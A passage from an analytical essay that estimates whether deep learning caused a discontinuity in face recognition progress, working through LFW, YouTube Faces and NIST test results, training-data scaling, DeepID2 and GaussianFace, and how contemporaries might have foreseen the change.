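9.2 × log₂(20.3 / 8.6) = 11.4 years

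A year had passed since the previous record, so the discontinuity is 10.4 years, just over the threshold. The result again depends on the scale. DeepFace's gain equals 7 years on the earlier trend when measured in accuracy points, and 19 years when measured in pairs per mistake.

The slope changed here as well. After DeepFace, the error halved again in about 11 months, based on the 95.12% that *FaceNet* (2015) reports for its system. The 2018 score of 97.6% is probably close to the limit, since about 100 of the 5,000 pairs had wrong labels and a perfect system would score about 98%.

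### How solid the eleven years are

The figure depends on a slow trend measured between two dates, two years apart. Four systems appeared in 2013, but their scores are within a point of one another, so they count as one observation. Because the earlier gain was so small, a modest error in it changes the figure a lot.

The published margins would make the answer almost meaningless. If 1.8 points is the standard error of both the 2011 and the 2013 score, the gain between them is 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.5. Changing the gain by one standard error in either direction puts DeepFace between 7 and 47 years ahead of the earlier trend. Within two standard errors, that trend could have been flat, in which case it would never reach DeepFace's score.

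Those margins are probably too wide, for the same reason as some on LFW. Each tenth of the benchmark has 500 pairs, so chance alone would give the ten scores a standard deviation of 1.9 points at 76.4% accuracy and 1.8 at 79.7%. The published figures match these almost exactly, so they look like standard deviations of the ten scores. If so, the standard error of the average is about 0.6, the earlier gain is 3.3 points give or take 0.8, and DeepFace's gain equals 9 to 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. Even with these narrower margins, the range includes the ten-year threshold.

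The wrong labels make no material difference to the result. Taigman and colleagues reported 92.5% for DeepFace after correcting them. The older systems have no corrected scores, but if they were as accurate on the mislabelled pairs as on the others, their scores would rise from 76.4% to about 77.5% and from 79.7% to about 80.9%. The formula then gives 11.2 years.

A more serious doubt is whether the trend of 2011 to 2013 was a fair guide to what the old methods could do, since the benchmark was still new and few teams had worked on it. The older approach kept improving during 2014. *A Compact and Discriminative Face Track Descriptor* (Parkhi, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014), presented at the same conference as DeepFace, beat the previous best result among systems without outside training data. Late that year Eigen-PEP, another system without deep learning, reached 84.8%. A trend from 2011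 to Eigen-PEP has a halving time of 5.4 years, which reduces DeepFace's gain over the 2013 record from eleven years of progress to less than seven. Nobody could have drawn that trend in June 2014, so it can't be used in a backtest, but it does suggest that the eleven-year figure is partly due to a slow start.

DeepFace also had different training data. It learned from 4.4 million labelled Facebook photographs, while the earlier systems on the results page learned from the benchmark's own pairs. On LFW, labelled outside faces greatly reduced error even with hand-designed features. At the end of 2013, the best error without outside faces was 3.4 times the best error with them. DeepFace cut the YouTube Faces error by a factor of 2.4. A good system of the older kind, trained on outside faces, might have made much of the same gain, but the results page has no such entry from before DeepFace. Part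 of the eleven-year jump may therefore be due to the first use of outside data on this benchmark.

That makes YouTube Faces a poor benchmark for measuring what deep learning alone contributed. It is still a fair measure of how suddenly the best available system improved. Face matching in video made a decade's worth of progress, at the old rate, within a year. By AI Impacts' standards, the jump is a substantial discontinuity, but hardly a robust one.

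More data did not by itself guarantee higher accuracy. DeepID2+ beat DeepFace on YouTube Faces with about a fifteenth as many images, and DeepFR beat FaceNet with about an eightieth as many. A rougher check, on LFW, is to compare how far each system was ahead of the trend in training-set size with how far it was ahead of the trend in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that the amount of training data behind LFW results grew about 100-fold between 2010 and 2014, though their own examples, 10,000 images in 2010 and 4 million for DeepFace, give 400-fold growth. The best system of 2013 used 99,773 labelled images, so the training set doubled roughly every 11 months between 2010 and 2013. At that rate, DeepFace's training set was about five years ahead of the trend, while its error was less than one year ahead. Sun and colleagues trained DeepID2 on 202,599 images, about twice as many as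 the best system of 2013 used, and reduced the error by about as much as four years of the earlier trend would have. They attributed this to training each network on two tasks at once, naming the person in a picture and keeping the templates of the same person close together.

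## How to check the finding against independent government tests

Anyone can download LFW and YouTube Faces, so a team can try many versions of its system on the test pairs and publish the best score. If teams did this more after 2013, part of the faster progress on those benchmarks would not reflect better systems. NIST keeps its test photographs hidden, which largely prevents this kind of selection.

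NIST's conditions are also closer to real use. A system with 97% accuracy on LFW, if it makes both kinds of error equally often, wrongly accepts about 3 in 100 pairs of photos of different people. NIST's older verification results are for systems set to accept only 1 in 1,000. Most entrants are companies that sell to governments. The samples are large enough to make chance errors negligible. A miss rate of 4.1% measured on 50,000 searches has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points.

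NIST held its large tests years apart and sometimes changed the task or the photographs between them, so combining the results into one trend takes more care than it does with LFW.

### Verification from 1993 to 2010

Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, collected the results below, all at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Year | System | Photographs | False non-match rate |
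|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Eigenfaces | FERET, taken in a laboratory | 79% |
| 1997 | University of Southern California | FERET | 54% |
| 2002 | Cognitec, Eyematic and Identix | US visa applications | 20% |
| 2006 | Toshiba | US visa applications | 2.6% |
| 2006 | Neven Vision | High-resolution, taken in a laboratory | 0.8% |
| 2010 | NEC | US visa applications | 0.3% |

Eigenfaces describes each face as a weighted mixture of standard face-like patterns. Researchers later rebuilt the method to get a figure for 1993, and their version needed someone to supply the position of the eyes. The 1997 system was fully automatic and made about a third fewer errors on the same photographs, which implies that the error rate halved every 7.3 years.

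The fall from 54% to 20% reflects both better software and a change of photographs. Grother and colleagues considered the two sets of photographs comparable because a baseline algorithm performed similarly on both, so they credited better algorithms with a significant part of the gain. Their argument is reasonable, but the change of photographs still makes the 1997–2002 rate much less certain than the later ones.

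From 2002 to 2010 the test used the same visa photographs, taken between about 1996 and 2002, of 37,440 people. Better cameras therefore cannot explain the fall in errors. The halving time is

8 / log₂(0.2 / 0.003) = 1.3 years

The error halved every 1.4 years in one four-year period and every 1.3 years in the other. Grother and colleagues describe this as a tenfold fall every four years, though the measured falls were nearly eightfold and nearly ninefold. Either way, commercial systems improved faster in the 2000s than the best LFW systems did between 2009 and 2013, when their error halved every 1.9 years.

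The type of photograph also made a large difference. In 2006 the best result on high-resolution laboratory portraits had less than a third of the errors of the best result on the visa pictures. That gap equals about two years of progress on the visa trend, so a change of photographs between two tests can easily look like a change in the software.

### Searching 1.6 million mugshots

In 2010 NIST began to test identification directly instead of simulating a search by running many separate comparisons. The main test is to find a person in a database of 1.6 million people built from police photographs. The rank-one miss rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that do not rank that person first.

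The next test, in October 2013, showed little progress. *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, a NIST press release from June 2014, reported that the four developers who entered both tests had improved by 10% to almost 30%. One had cut its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4%. According to a 2018 report by Grother and colleagues, the Japanese company NEC reduced its misses 1.4-fold, and the other three developers, Neurotechnology, Cognitec and Morpho, reduced theirs 1.1-fold. The tests were 44 months apart, so at those rates misses would halve every 7.6 years for NEC and about every 27 years for the others.

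The best system's miss rate in 2010 is uncertain. The report on that year's test gives the system a 92% chance of putting the right person first, or an 8% miss rate. A NIST press release from November 2018 gives 5%, and working backwards from NEC's 4.1% in 2013 gives 5.7%. The original 2010 figures probably come from a harder mix of photographs. In 2010 the best system missed 15% of people at a setting that allowed one false candidate in every ten searches. In 2013 the best missed only 9.7% at a setting about a hundred times stricter, and a 30% improvement on the same pictures could hardly produce that change.

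NIST's own like-for-like comparison is therefore the safer guide. But even the 8% figure, which makes improvement from 2010 to 2013 look fastest, gives a halving time of 3.8 years.

NIST ran the next test of this kind in 2018. It repeated the 2013 test exactly, with the same photographs and database size, on software submitted up to June 2018.

| The right person was not | October 2013 | June 2018 | Halving time |
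|---|---|---|---|
| in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 1.1 years |
| in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% | 1.1 years |
| above a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 1.8 years |

NEC had the best results in 2013. Microsoft had the best 2018 results in the first two rows, and the Chinese company Yitu had the best in the third. In 2013, 2,043 of 50,000 searches failed to put the right person first, and 1,929 of those succeeded in 2018.

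The strict threshold lets only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database return any candidate. This is far more demanding than the old verification rule. If each comparison has a false match rate *f*, the chance of at least one false match in a database of *N* people is

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

If *N* is 1.6 million and the result is 0.001, *f* must be about 1 in 1.6 billion. The right person can rank first in a search and still score too low to pass the threshold.

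Grother and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller at this setting partly because published research concentrated on ranking the right person first. About 28 developers beat the best 2013 system on that measure, but only about 19 did so at the strict threshold.

Wrong labels may also hide some of the progress. In the 2013 photographs, a few people appear under more than one identity, so a system that correctly matches two pictures of the same person can be marked as making a false match. Grother and colleagues checked for this problem in the 2018 photographs by examining 330 apparent false matches from each of two systems. About 46% showed the same person twice, and the reviewers could not decide about another third. Such labels affect the most accurate systems most, because those systems give the mislabelled pairs high scores and so need a higher threshold. The true improvement at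 the strict setting was probably more than sixfold, but these figures do not show how much more.

### Was the slowdown the exception?

Across the NIST tests, the error halved every 1.3 years from 2002 to 2010, fell very little until late 2013, and then halved every 1.1 years until 2018. On these numbers, progress in the deep learning years was only slightly faster than from 2002 to 2010, and the slow period between them stands out.

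Whether there was a jump depends on the choice of baseline. The fall from 4.1% to 0.23% is 4.2 halvings. At NEC's pace between 2010 and 2013, that would have taken about 31 years. It took 4.7 years, which puts the field about 27 years ahead of its trend, far beyond AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At the 2002–2010 pace, it would have taken 5.5 years, so the lead is less than one year.

Progress looks slower still over the whole period from 2010 to 2018, when the rank-one miss rate halved every 1.6 to 1.9 years, depending on which 2010 figure is right. If the visa trend was the field's normal pace, deep learning had not yet brought the field back to that trend by June 2018, and AI Impacts' procedure would find no discontinuity.

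All of this depends on joining two different series in 2010. The earlier series measures verification on visa photographs, and the later one measures identification on mugshots. The apparent slowdown also begins in 2010.

The change of task explains only a small part of the difference between the series. NIST found in 2013 that a tenfold larger database multiplied the error rate by only about 1.2. A search among 1,000 people is roughly as hard as verification at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, since in both cases the right person has to outscore about a thousand strangers. Shrinking the database from 1.6 million people to 1,000 is 3.2 tenfold reductions, which would divide the error rate by about 1.8 (1.2 to the power 3.2). NEC's estimated 5.7% miss rate in 2010 would therefore fall to around 3%, although this extends the 2013 pattern well below the 160,000 people that NIST tested. NEC's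 error on the visa photographs in 2010 was 0.3%.

Most of that tenfold gap must come from differences in the pictures. Visa applicants cooperate, the photographer follows a specification, and an official checks the result. Mugshots vary more in pose, lighting and expression. Webcam pictures make up 14% of the wider police collection, and searches with them fail about three times as often.

Progress is not necessarily slower on harder photographs, though. We cannot tell from the available results whether the older methods improved at different rates on the two kinds of photograph. The record has no mugshot results from before 2010, and the visa verification series has no point for 2013 because *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014) covered only identification.

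In the 2018 results, the measured pace varied with the setting even on the same photographs, from a halving time of 1.1 years for first place to 1.8 years at the strict threshold. But that range is far too narrow to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.6 years. Results on LFW, whose news photographs vary much more than visa pictures, improved steadily before deep learning, and the pace rose in 2012 and 2013. Researchers were still finding better methods for difficult pictures while NIST's entrants were barely improving.

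However, LFW is an easier test than a search among 1.6 million people, and its leading teams were gaining from large sets of labelled faces from outside the benchmark. The four companies may have been slower to make similar changes, or the changes may have helped less at NIST's settings.

Most plausibly, the older methods did very well on carefully taken portraits but struggled with less controlled ones. Grother and colleagues attribute the later gains to software that copes better with poor images and with ageing. They also reported in 2018 that some Microsoft systems very often recognised the few side views left in a set of frontal mugshots. If this account is right, there was a real break on difficult photographs, but its size is uncertain. The earlier mugshot trend consists of one interval and four developers, which is too weak a baseline to support a claim that the field jumped 27 years.

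### The years without a comparable test

The NIST results are also poor evidence about timing. The companies submitted their software for the earlier test in October 2013, the month of the last LFW record before deep learning. NIST's report on that test came out in May 2014, the month DeepFace appeared on the LFW results page. The next comparable test began in February 2018.

In between, NIST published reports on estimating age and sex, on faces in video, and on a 2017 competition that used photographs of people who were not cooperating in being photographed. In February 2017 it started the verification test that is still running. None of this work repeated the search among 1.6 million mugshots, so the two end points fit both a steady halving of errors every 13 months and four years of slow progress followed by a sharp drop.

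Some of the gain came late. Between February and June 2018, most developers halved their errors, and Neurotechnology cut its errors fivefold. Developers could not have kept up that pace since 2013, because at one halving every four months, all 4.2 halvings would have taken less than a year and a half. Many companies were probably catching up with methods that others already used.

Evidence about what caused the gains has to come from outside the black-box tests. NIST's 2018 press release says that all the top systems that year used convolutional networks, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributes the gains to them on the basis of discussions with developers. There is little reason to doubt this, but it is weaker evidence than DeepFace's experiments with parts of the system removed. In the press release, Patrick Grother said that such networks "didn't exist five years ago".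 Researchers had used one to compare faces in 2005, so this cannot be literally true, but it may fairly describe the industry's products in 2013.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four convolutional networks, one from 2015, one from 2016 and two from 2017. The test had only 20 pairs of faces, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people, and the researchers chose pairs that were hard for both people and earlier software.

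The 184 human participants included 57 forensic facial examiners, who compare faces professionally and may testify in court, and 30 facial reviewers, who do faster and less formal comparisons. The others were 13 "superrecognizers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. All the participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pictures showed the same person to certain that they did not. The networks gave each pair a similarity score.

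The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, so it allows comparison between people who use the rating scale differently.

| Network | AUC | Human group with the closest median |
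|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | Students (0.68) |
| 2016 | 0.76 | Fingerprint examiners (0.76) |
| 2017, first | 0.85 | Superrecognizers (0.83) and facial reviewers (0.87) |
| 2017, second | 0.96 | Forensic facial examiners (0.93) |

With 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, there are 96 ways to compare a same-person pair with a different-person pair. The 2015 network got about 31 of these the wrong way round, and the better 2017 network got about 4 wrong. Errors therefore halved roughly three times in two years, faster than in any long stretch of the NIST record.

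This rate is very rough. If a system gives one different-person pair too high a score, it can lose up to 12 of the 96 comparisons, or 0.125 of AUC. The gap between the two 2017 networks is smaller than that, so a single pair could account for it. All four networks also came from university groups, so the list is a poor guide to the best system available each year.

The study is more useful for judging the direction of progress. The networks kept improving on its hard pairs through 2017, which suggests that LFW scores levelled off after mid-2015 because the test had become too easy. But all four were deep networks, so the study gives no evidence of how fast the field was moving before the switch to deep learning. NIST (2019) later added the same twenty pairs to its own verification report.

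### NIST's tests since 2018

Progress continued through 2018. On a newer and larger set of mugshots, with 12 million people in the database, Microsoft's June system failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. An NEC system from that autumn failed in 0.31%. Excluding failures caused by unsuitable pictures and wrong labels, the error rate halved in about four months, from 0.27% to 0.13%.

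The correction matters because the new set contains many unusable pictures. Grother and colleagues examined 600 searches in which at least one of the two leading systems had failed to find the right person in the top 50. About 15% paired photographs of different people, and about 30% included a picture of a tattoo that contained a face. Together, these two kinds of error account for 0.18% of all searches, so no system could fairly achieve a lower miss rate than that.

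Later NIST figures are difficult to compare with the older ones. The new mugshots are harder than those in the 2013 test, because the earlier set included only pictures in which a face detector from about 2009 could find a face. At most settings, the same software misses roughly twice as many people on the new set. Comparing a 2013 result on the old pictures with a 2018 result on the new ones would therefore understate the progress.

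NIST (2019) replaced the mugshots in its verification test with a set whose identity labels were much more reliable. This substantially lowered the measured false non-match rates, so part of any fall between results from before and after the change is due to the new images.

By early 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 identification algorithms from over 100 developers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* described the newest algorithms' improvements as incremental.

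The verification test included more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, and its leaders had changed little since January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The test now sets the false match rate at 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the results up to 2010. At the stricter rate, the system ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs wrongly rejects 1.08% of genuine pairs. The best system of 2010 wrongly rejected 0.3%, but on carefully taken visa photographs and at the looser rate.

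In identification, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it ranked first in most of the scenarios, including mugshot searches among 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. If the two entries were about a year apart, its errors were halving at least every 1.4 years, close to the pace of the 2000s. But the company was reporting its own gain in one scenario and didn't give the error rates, and a company that started behind the leader can improve faster than the frontier.

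Much of the remaining difficulty in mugshot searches comes from ageing. In the 2018 tests, Microsoft's system missed 0.32% of people when the photographs were two years apart and 1.6% when they were eighteen years apart. In November 2024, Biometric Update reported in *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* that NIST planned to extend its tests to photographs taken twenty years apart. NIST was also preparing a report on the gap between the prototypes companies submit and the systems their customers use.

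## How to look for early signs of the change

No deep network held the LFW record before March 2014, so any early sign of the change has to come from weaker entries on the results page, results in neighbouring fields, or the data that researchers were collecting. Such signs are easy to find afterwards because we know which ones to look for, but it is harder to judge whether they would have stood out at the time.

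### Guarding against hindsight

The simplest safeguard is to use only evidence published before a cut-off date, set here just before the Face++ preprint of March 2014. This excludes some of the most persuasive evidence, such as DeepFace's experiments on the value of more data, which came out together with the result they help to explain.

It also helps to write down what each sign would have led someone to expect, with a number or a date, and to search just as hard for signs that pointed to a different outcome. In 2011, for example, Pinto and Cox screened 12,832 designs for multi-layer image features by brute force, without training any of the filters. Learned-Miller and colleagues list Pinto and Cox's best combination at 88.13% accuracy, which was closer to the record of its day than any neural network got before 2014. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the approach to lead to further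 gains, but nobody set a later LFW record that way.

### Neural networks on faces, 2005 to 2013

Researchers had applied convolutional networks to faces since the late 1990s. In 2005 Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun trained one for verification. They ran two pictures through copies of the same network and used the distance between the outputs to decide whether the pictures showed the same person. LFW did not exist yet, so they tested it on an older database, and their results don't fit into the LFW series.

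Nair and Hinton applied neural networks to LFW in 2010 and scored 80.73%. They shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels to keep the computation manageable. They also corrected the alignment by hand, which LFW's rules forbid, so a fully automatic version would probably have scored lower. Their main interest was a new kind of unit, the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

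In *Learning Hierarchical Representations for Face Verification with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, Huang, Lee and Learned-Miller (2012) used images of 150 by 150 pixels. Their network learned without labels, by modelling what face images look like, and a separate step then learned to compare its features. It scored 86.88%, against 87.18% for hand-designed features in the same pipeline, and combining the two gave 87.77%. Huang and colleagues called this the state of the art because they put the best earlier methods at 84% to 86%. But systems that used labelled outside faces did better, and even among those that didn't, Pinto and Cox had already scored slightly higher.

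Sun, Wang and Tang made the most ambitious attempt in December 2013, in *Hybrid Deep Learning for Face Verification*. They trained 60 convolutional networks, each of which took the same region of both faces as input and predicted whether the two belonged to one person. A small network then combined the 60 outputs. The existing face collections were unsuitable because one had only 200 people and the images behind the 2013 records were not public, so they collected 87,628 pictures of 5,436 celebrities from the web. They reached 92.52%.

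The table sets these entries against the best error under any rules at the end of the same year.

| Year | Neural network entry | Error (%) | Best error (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Nair and Hinton | 19.27 | 10.50 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | Huang and colleagues | 12.23 | 6.70 | 1.8 |
| 2013 | Hybrid network | 7.48 | 3.67 | 2.0 |

Someone watching only the best score would have seen none of this. Plotting the networks separately would have shown steady progress, with their error halving about every 2.6 years between the conferences of June 2010 and December 2013. But the record error halved every 2.3 years over the same period, so the two trend lines would never have crossed. The networks' trend would have reached the Face++ error of 2.7% in the autumn of 2017.

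Three points from three groups, with different rules and data, make a weak trend. Still, they don't suggest that networks were about to take over, and a closer look at the 2013 result weakens the case for networks. The hybrid network scored 91.75% without labelled outside pictures, and adding 87,628 celebrity photographs removed only 9% of its errors. High-dimensional features, one of that year's hand-designed systems, made 29% fewer errors after 99,773 outside pictures were added. On this evidence, the older methods were making better use of extra data.

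Huang and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for networks in 2012. Features learned from unlabelled pictures almost matched descriptors that experts had refined for years. But adding the learned features to those descriptors removed only about 5% of the errors, which suggests they were more a useful supplement than a replacement.

### The ImageNet result

The stronger sign came from object recognition. AlexNet, the convolutional network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built, won the ImageNet contest in the autumn of 2012, about eighteen months before DeepFace. *Deep learning and face recognition* (Balaban, 2015) reports that AlexNet improved on competing hand-designed features by 37%.

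The amount of hardware needed for the result mattered too. Google researchers had recently set an ImageNet record with a network that they first trained on YouTube images using 1,000 machines. According to Balaban, the 2012 winners got similar performance from one computer with two graphics processors. University groups could therefore afford to try the method.

There were good reasons to expect the method to work on faces. A face is a kind of object, and older systems for object recognition and face verification relied on the same sort of hand-designed features. Deep networks were also doing well in speech recognition by 2012, so the gains were not specific to ImageNet. The winning ImageNet network used the rectified linear units that Nair and Hinton had tried on faces two years earlier. The 2010 system with those units scored poorly on LFW, and very few people would have picked them out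 as the important part of that paper.

There were also good reasons for doubt. ImageNet programs choose among categories seen in training, whereas a verification system must compare people it has never seen. Huang and colleagues pointed out that telling faces apart requires much finer distinctions than classifying general images. Objects can also appear anywhere in a picture, so ImageNet-style networks use pooling to ignore exact position. Face systems align the picture first, so exact position carries information, as Taigman and colleagues argued when they limited DeepFace to one pooling layer.

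Data was the biggest obstacle. Most people in LFW appear in only one picture. Hu, Yang and colleagues later trained single networks on LFW alone in *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning*. Their best one scored 78.82% with a simple comparison, and making the network larger lowered the score. This result came after the cut-off, but a forecaster in 2012 could have guessed it from the size of the public face sets.

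A forecaster could have crudely estimated the size of the improvement by applying the 37% cut in errors from ImageNet to the LFW record. The record error at the end of 2012 was 6.70%, which gives a forecast of 4.2%. Hand-designed features achieved a lower error within ten months. Applied to the 3.67% record at the end of 2013, the same rule gives 2.3%, fairly close to the 2.65% that DeepFace reached the following spring.

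### The growth of training data

Another possible sign was the size of the labelled data sets. The best systems of 2013 used about 100,000 pictures, DeepFace used 4.4 million, and FaceNet, in 2015, used about 260 million. These figures alone don't show that the growth in data explains the fall in errors, or that anyone who tracked data would have seen it coming.

Three teams tested how the amount of data affected their own systems. They used different measures of error, so the figures can be compared only within each system. The last column gives the average reduction in error for each doubling of the data since the row above.

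| System and measure | Training images | Error (%) | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, naming people in Facebook photographs | 440,000 | 20.7 | – |
| | 880,000 | 15.1 | 27% |
| | 2.2 million | 10.9 | 22% |
| | 4.4 million | 8.7 | 20% |
| Baidu, LFW pairs | 150,000 | 3.1 | – |
| | 450,000 | 1.35 | 41% |
| | 1.2 million | 0.87 | 27% |
| FaceNet, same-person pairs missed at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million | 23.7 | – |
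| | 26 million | 14.9 | 13% |
| | 52 million | 14.9 | 0% |
| | 260 million | 13.8 | 3% |

More training data helped every system, but it helped less as the training sets grew. The gains in *FaceNet* nearly vanish after 26 million pictures, although the test used a small version of the network and a larger one might have gained more. The paper reports that the first tenfold increase in data cut error by 60%, but the figure calculated from its own rates is 37%. Liu and colleagues at Baidu also raised the number of people pictured from 1,500 to 18,000, so their results probably exaggerate the effect of adding pictures.

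Accuracy also depends on how many different people the training pictures show. In *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017), a training set with about four times as many pictures as another but only a quarter as many people gave lower accuracy. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) reports that a network of a given size eventually gains little from extra data.

These results suggest that data matters, but they don't explain the order in which systems improved. If each doubling of data cut error by 20%, DeepFace, with 44 times as much data as the 2013 record system, should have reached an LFW error of about 1.1%, but its error was 2.65%. DeepID2 got below 1.1% with only one doubling.

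A better test is to follow one laboratory, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, over six months. It replaced its hybrid network with DeepID, described in *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes* (2014), and then with DeepID2.

| System | Training images | LFW error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid network | 87,628 | 7.48 |
| DeepID, original data | 87,628 | 3.95 |
| DeepID, more data | 202,599 | 2.55 |
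| DeepID2 | 202,599 | 0.85 |

The error halved 3.1 times from the hybrid network to DeepID2. The step that added data accounts for 0.6 of those halvings, about a fifth. The other two steps changed the method and used the same pictures as the system before.

The training task changed first. The hybrid network learned to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, a yes-or-no answer for each pair. DeepID, like DeepFace, learned to identify the person in each picture from thousands of candidates. Identification requires much more of the features, because they must separate each person in the training set from all the others. The labels for it were already available, since forming same-person pairs requires knowing who is in the pictures.

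Deep networks still needed a minimum amount of data. A network trained to identify thousands of people needs enough labelled pictures of each, and LFW had too few. The growth of face datasets therefore helps to explain why deep networks became competitive around 2014, but it explains much less of how far their error fell afterwards.

### How DeepID2 works

DeepID2 learns from two objectives at once. The first is the naming task, with the same penalty as in DeepFace. The second applies to pairs of pictures. If f₁ and f₂ are the templates of two pictures, the penalty is

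½ ‖f₁ − f₂‖² for the same person

½ max(0, m − ‖f₁ − f₂‖)² for different people

where ‖f₁ − f₂‖ is the distance between the templates. Two pictures of one person cost more the further apart their templates are, and pictures of different people cost something only when they are closer than the margin *m*.

The naming task alone separates different people's templates but leaves each person's own templates scattered, because pose, light and age still affect them. The pair penalty reduces that scatter. When Sun and colleagues tested a single network using plain distance between templates, it scored 86.43% with naming alone and 94.95% with both objectives. Keeping only the part of the penalty that pulls same-person pictures together gave 94.43%, while keeping only the part that pushes different people apart gave no improvement. The pair penalty without the naming task also did worse than the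 combination.

A single DeepID2 network, trained on one crop of the face and paired with a statistical comparison step from 2012, reached 95.43%, below the 2013 record for hand-designed features. Sun and colleagues then trained 200 networks on crops that differed in position, scale and colour, and chose the 25 most useful crops. Combining the outputs of the networks for those crops raised accuracy to 98.97%. They repeated the selection on the remaining crops until they had seven sets, and combining all seven gave the published 99.15%. Much of DeepID2's advantage over DeepFace therefore came from combining many views of a face, which designers of hand-made features had been doing for years.

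### How GaussianFace works

GaussianFace is a problem for any account that credits deep learning with the whole change. Lu and Tang (2014) describe the system in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. It used local binary patterns, the standard hand-designed feature, and no deep network. Lu and Tang were at the same university as the DeepID team, and Tang worked on both projects. They considered deep networks inflexible because a designer has to fix the number of layers and units in advance.

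The system rests on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the answer for a new example from the answers for known ones and gives more weight to those that resemble it. Resemblance has a formula, whose main term is

k(a, b) = θ₀ exp(−½ Σ_m θ_m (a_m − b_m)²)

Here *a* and *b* are two examples, each described by a short list of numbers, and θ_m sets how much a difference in the *m*-th number counts. Training adjusts both the θ values and the lists so that examples of the same person end up close together and examples of different people end up far apart.

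Lu and Tang's main addition was to train on several different collections at once. They drew 40,000 pairs from each of four sets: laboratory portraits with controlled pose and lighting, photographs of people aged 16 to 77, web pictures, and life photographs. An extra term in the training formula rewards settings that carry information over from these sets to LFW. This was meant to keep the model from fitting the peculiarities of any one collection.

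The tests show that the value of data depends heavily on the method. When GaussianFace was used to extract features, adding all four outside datasets to LFW's pictures cut the error from 10.67% to 2.21%, or by 79%. The same additions cut an older statistical model's error from 13.37% to 10.79%, or by 19%. Using GaussianFace both to extract the features and to make the final decision brought the error down to 1.48%.

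That result beat DeepFace with far fewer pictures. Even if nobody had tried deep networks in 2014, GaussianFace would have put the LFW record nearly two years ahead of its old trend. But it did not lead to a series of better systems, perhaps partly because of its computing demands. The model compares every training pair with every other, so 160,000 pairs require a table of 25.6 billion entries. Lu and Tang had to approximate this table by comparing each pair with a small set of representative points. Deep networks process their training data in small batches and need no such table, so they could keep using larger collections.

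### What an observer could have known

By the end of 2012 a careful observer could have known that a convolutional network running on affordable hardware had beaten hand-designed features by a wide margin on general images, and that learned features had nearly matched hand-designed ones on faces. Labelled face sets had reached about 100,000 pictures, and companies held far more. In 2011 Taigman and Wolf, later two of DeepFace's four developers, had described a collection of almost 31 billion faces at Face.com. It was reasonable to expect that someone would soon train a large network on a large face collection and that it might do very well, but there was little basis for predicting a date.

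A year later, the general case for deep learning was stronger, but the direct evidence from face verification was worse. Researchers were using convolutional networks to locate the eyes and mouth, the step before alignment, and Sun and colleagues built their hybrid system on one of these networks. But fourteen months after the ImageNet result, that system made twice as many errors as the best hand-designed one. An observer who had become more confident in deep learning in 2012 might well have lost that confidence.

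The best argument against doing so was that nobody had yet published the obvious experiment of training a network to name thousands of people from a very large set of photographs. Both parts of the idea were already public. The ImageNet winner had learned by naming categories, and face researchers had for several years built features from classifiers that told individuals apart. Photographs were also plentiful. Balaban cites a 2013 estimate that users uploaded 350 million pictures a day to Facebook, and at that rate DeepFace's 4.4 million training pictures equal about 18 minutes of uploads. Few uploads came with reliable names, but a company needed only a tiny share of them.

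Even an observer who took all of these signs seriously would have underestimated the progress. Extending the 2009–2013 trend from the October 2013 record to December 2014, then cutting the result by 37% to allow for a jump the size of the one on ImageNet, gives a predicted error of about 1.5%. The actual record that month was 0.53%.

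## How to find what experts predicted at the time

Signs that look convincing in hindsight may have convinced nobody at the time, so it helps to check what people in the field expected. Researchers, officials and companies said a great deal about the future of face recognition between 2003 and early 2014, but little of it is precise enough to score.

### What counts as a forecast

A statement can serve as a forecast if it predates the event and is about something specific that was later measured.

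A prediction must be dated by when its exact wording was written. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, and two colleagues presented experiments on face recognition at a security conference in August 2011. In the journal article that followed, *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014), they predicted that accuracy would keep improving as researchers turned to more difficult pictures. But the article cites DeepFace and mentions the iPhone 6, which went on sale in September 2014. Dating the prediction to the 2011 talk would credit them with foreseeing a result they had already read about.

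Some predictions are hard to test because they are vague. Acquisti said in CNNMoney's *Your face on Facebook is key to personal info* (2011) that "soon, anyone may run face recognition anywhere", but he gave no year or level of accuracy, so almost any outcome would fit.

### The Face Recognition Grand Challenge

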